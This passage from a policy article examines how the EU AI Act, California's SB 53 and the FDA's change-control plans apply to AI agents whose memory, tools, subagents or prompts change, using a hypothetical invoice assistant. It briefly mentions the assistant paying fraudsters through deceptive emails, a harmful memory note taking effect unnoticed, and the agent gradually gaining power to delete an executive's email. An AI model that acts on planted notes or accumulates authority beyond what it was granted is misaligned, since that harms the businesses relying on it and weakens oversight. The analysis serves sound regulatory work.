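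The code therefore allows for the possibility that tools can make a description of a model out of date. But it covers only the model's developer and very large risks, so one accounts department connecting a payment tool would not trigger an update.

California's SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is large enough to require a report. The test can therefore change with the technology, but two companies could make the same change and only one would have to report it.

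### Approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a method for regulating medical devices that change. Normally, a manufacturer that significantly changes an approved device has to apply again. With a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer can describe future changes in its first application, and the FDA reviews them along with the device. In February 2020, for example, the FDA authorised software that guides users through an ultrasound scan of the heart, together with a plan for modifying the software later.

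The FDA's guidance divides a plan into three parts:

1. A description of the modifications, which should be specific enough for the manufacturer to test.
2. A protocol for making them. It covers the data, any retraining, the tests and pass marks, and how updates will reach users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the modifications could affect one another.

The manufacturer can release a planned change without another application, but only if it passes its tests. A change outside the plan may need a new application, and the device must stay within its intended use. The plan can cover automatic updates and updates that differ from one hospital to another.

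The invoice assistant's maker could write a similar plan for its prompts. It might allow itself to reword the instructions but not to change the approval rules. Before each release, it would test the assistant on 500 invoices and 200 deceptive emails, and go ahead only if the assistant matched at least 485 invoices and paid no fraudster. The maker wouldn't need to predict each new prompt's effect, because it would measure that effect before customers received the prompt.

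This works less well for memory, because a note can take effect in the next session without anyone releasing anything. The maker could hold new notes back until a weekly test, but the assistant would then be slower to learn from corrections. The maker could instead let notes take effect at once, block any that claim to give approval, and test copies of the memory every month, but a harmful note could then go unnoticed for up to a month.

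Customers' own changes are even harder to plan for. A medical device manufacturer usually controls what goes into its device, whereas the building firm can connect a tool that the assistant's maker has never heard of. A plan could list the tested tools, and the maker could state that its test results don't apply to others.

### Four changes to the invoice assistant

Processing invoices does not normally make an agent high-risk under the AI Act. Nannini and colleagues list data protection law as the main concern for accounting agents, unless the agents assess people's creditworthiness. The assistant probably has to tell suppliers' staff that they are corresponding with an AI system, but no change to its memory, tools, subagents or prompt would by itself require new technical documentation under the Act. SB 53 wouldn't require a new report either, because none of these changes modifies the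 frontier model.

A change of purpose could bring the assistant under the high-risk rules. Suppose the dental clinics start using it in 2028 to decide which patients may pay in instalments. They would then be using it to assess people's creditworthiness, and they could make this change without touching the software. Under Article 25, the clinics would become the provider of a high-risk system and would have to document it. The maker would have to give them technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that the assistant must not be turned into a high-risk system. The words "not payroll or tax" on the assistant's card probably wouldn't be enough.

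The system's classification also depends on the maker's sales materials. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider can't avoid the high-risk category by excluding high-risk uses in its terms while promoting them elsewhere. If the maker advertised the assistant for patient credit, it would be the provider of a high-risk system from the start.

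Suppose the maker sells a version for patient credit, and that version has passed its conformity assessment. The table shows how the AI Act applies to four later changes.

| Change | Substantial modification? | Who would have to document it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant saves a note that patients from one district pay late | Unclear | Probably the maker |
| A clinic connects a tool that reads patients' bank records | Probably, unless the assessment covered such tools | The clinic, as the new provider |
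| The assistant starts a subagent to check one patient's payments | Probably not, if the assessment covered the rule for creating subagents | The maker documents the rule; the clinic keeps the logs |
| The maker revises the prompt | Depends on the effect and on whether the maker planned it | The maker |

The note is the hardest case. It could lead the assistant to treat patients unfairly because of where they live, which would affect its compliance. If the maker's assessment covered notes about individual patients but not about whole districts, the exception for planned learning might not apply. Article 25 makes a third party responsible when it modifies a system, but neither the clinic nor the maker wrote the note. The maker is the most likely to be responsible because it designed the memory, but the text doesn't settle the question.

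With the bank-records tool, it is clearer who made the change. But the clinic would have to document a model and harness it didn't build, so it would depend on the maker's cooperation. If the operator of an approved tool server added the same function, the clinic might not know. The Act requires the maker and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and help the maker needs to comply, and that agreement could include notice of new functions.

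The subagent doesn't need its own technical documentation if it stays within limits that the maker described and tested. Correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt would need at most a new version number in the documentation, but adding an instruction to stop asking staff before refusing credit would weaken human oversight and probably require a new assessment.

Under Article 26, a deployer such as a clinic must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, tell the provider about risks and serious incidents, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. But CERRE points out that the Act doesn't appear to require someone who modifies a system to notify the original provider. The original provider could require this in its contract.

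Small changes can also add up, as they did when the invoice assistant gained the power to delete the managing director's email. CERRE suggests that regulators could require a periodic check of whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification. The reviewer should compare an agent's current authority with its authority at the last full assessment, because comparing it only with last month's would miss gradual changes.
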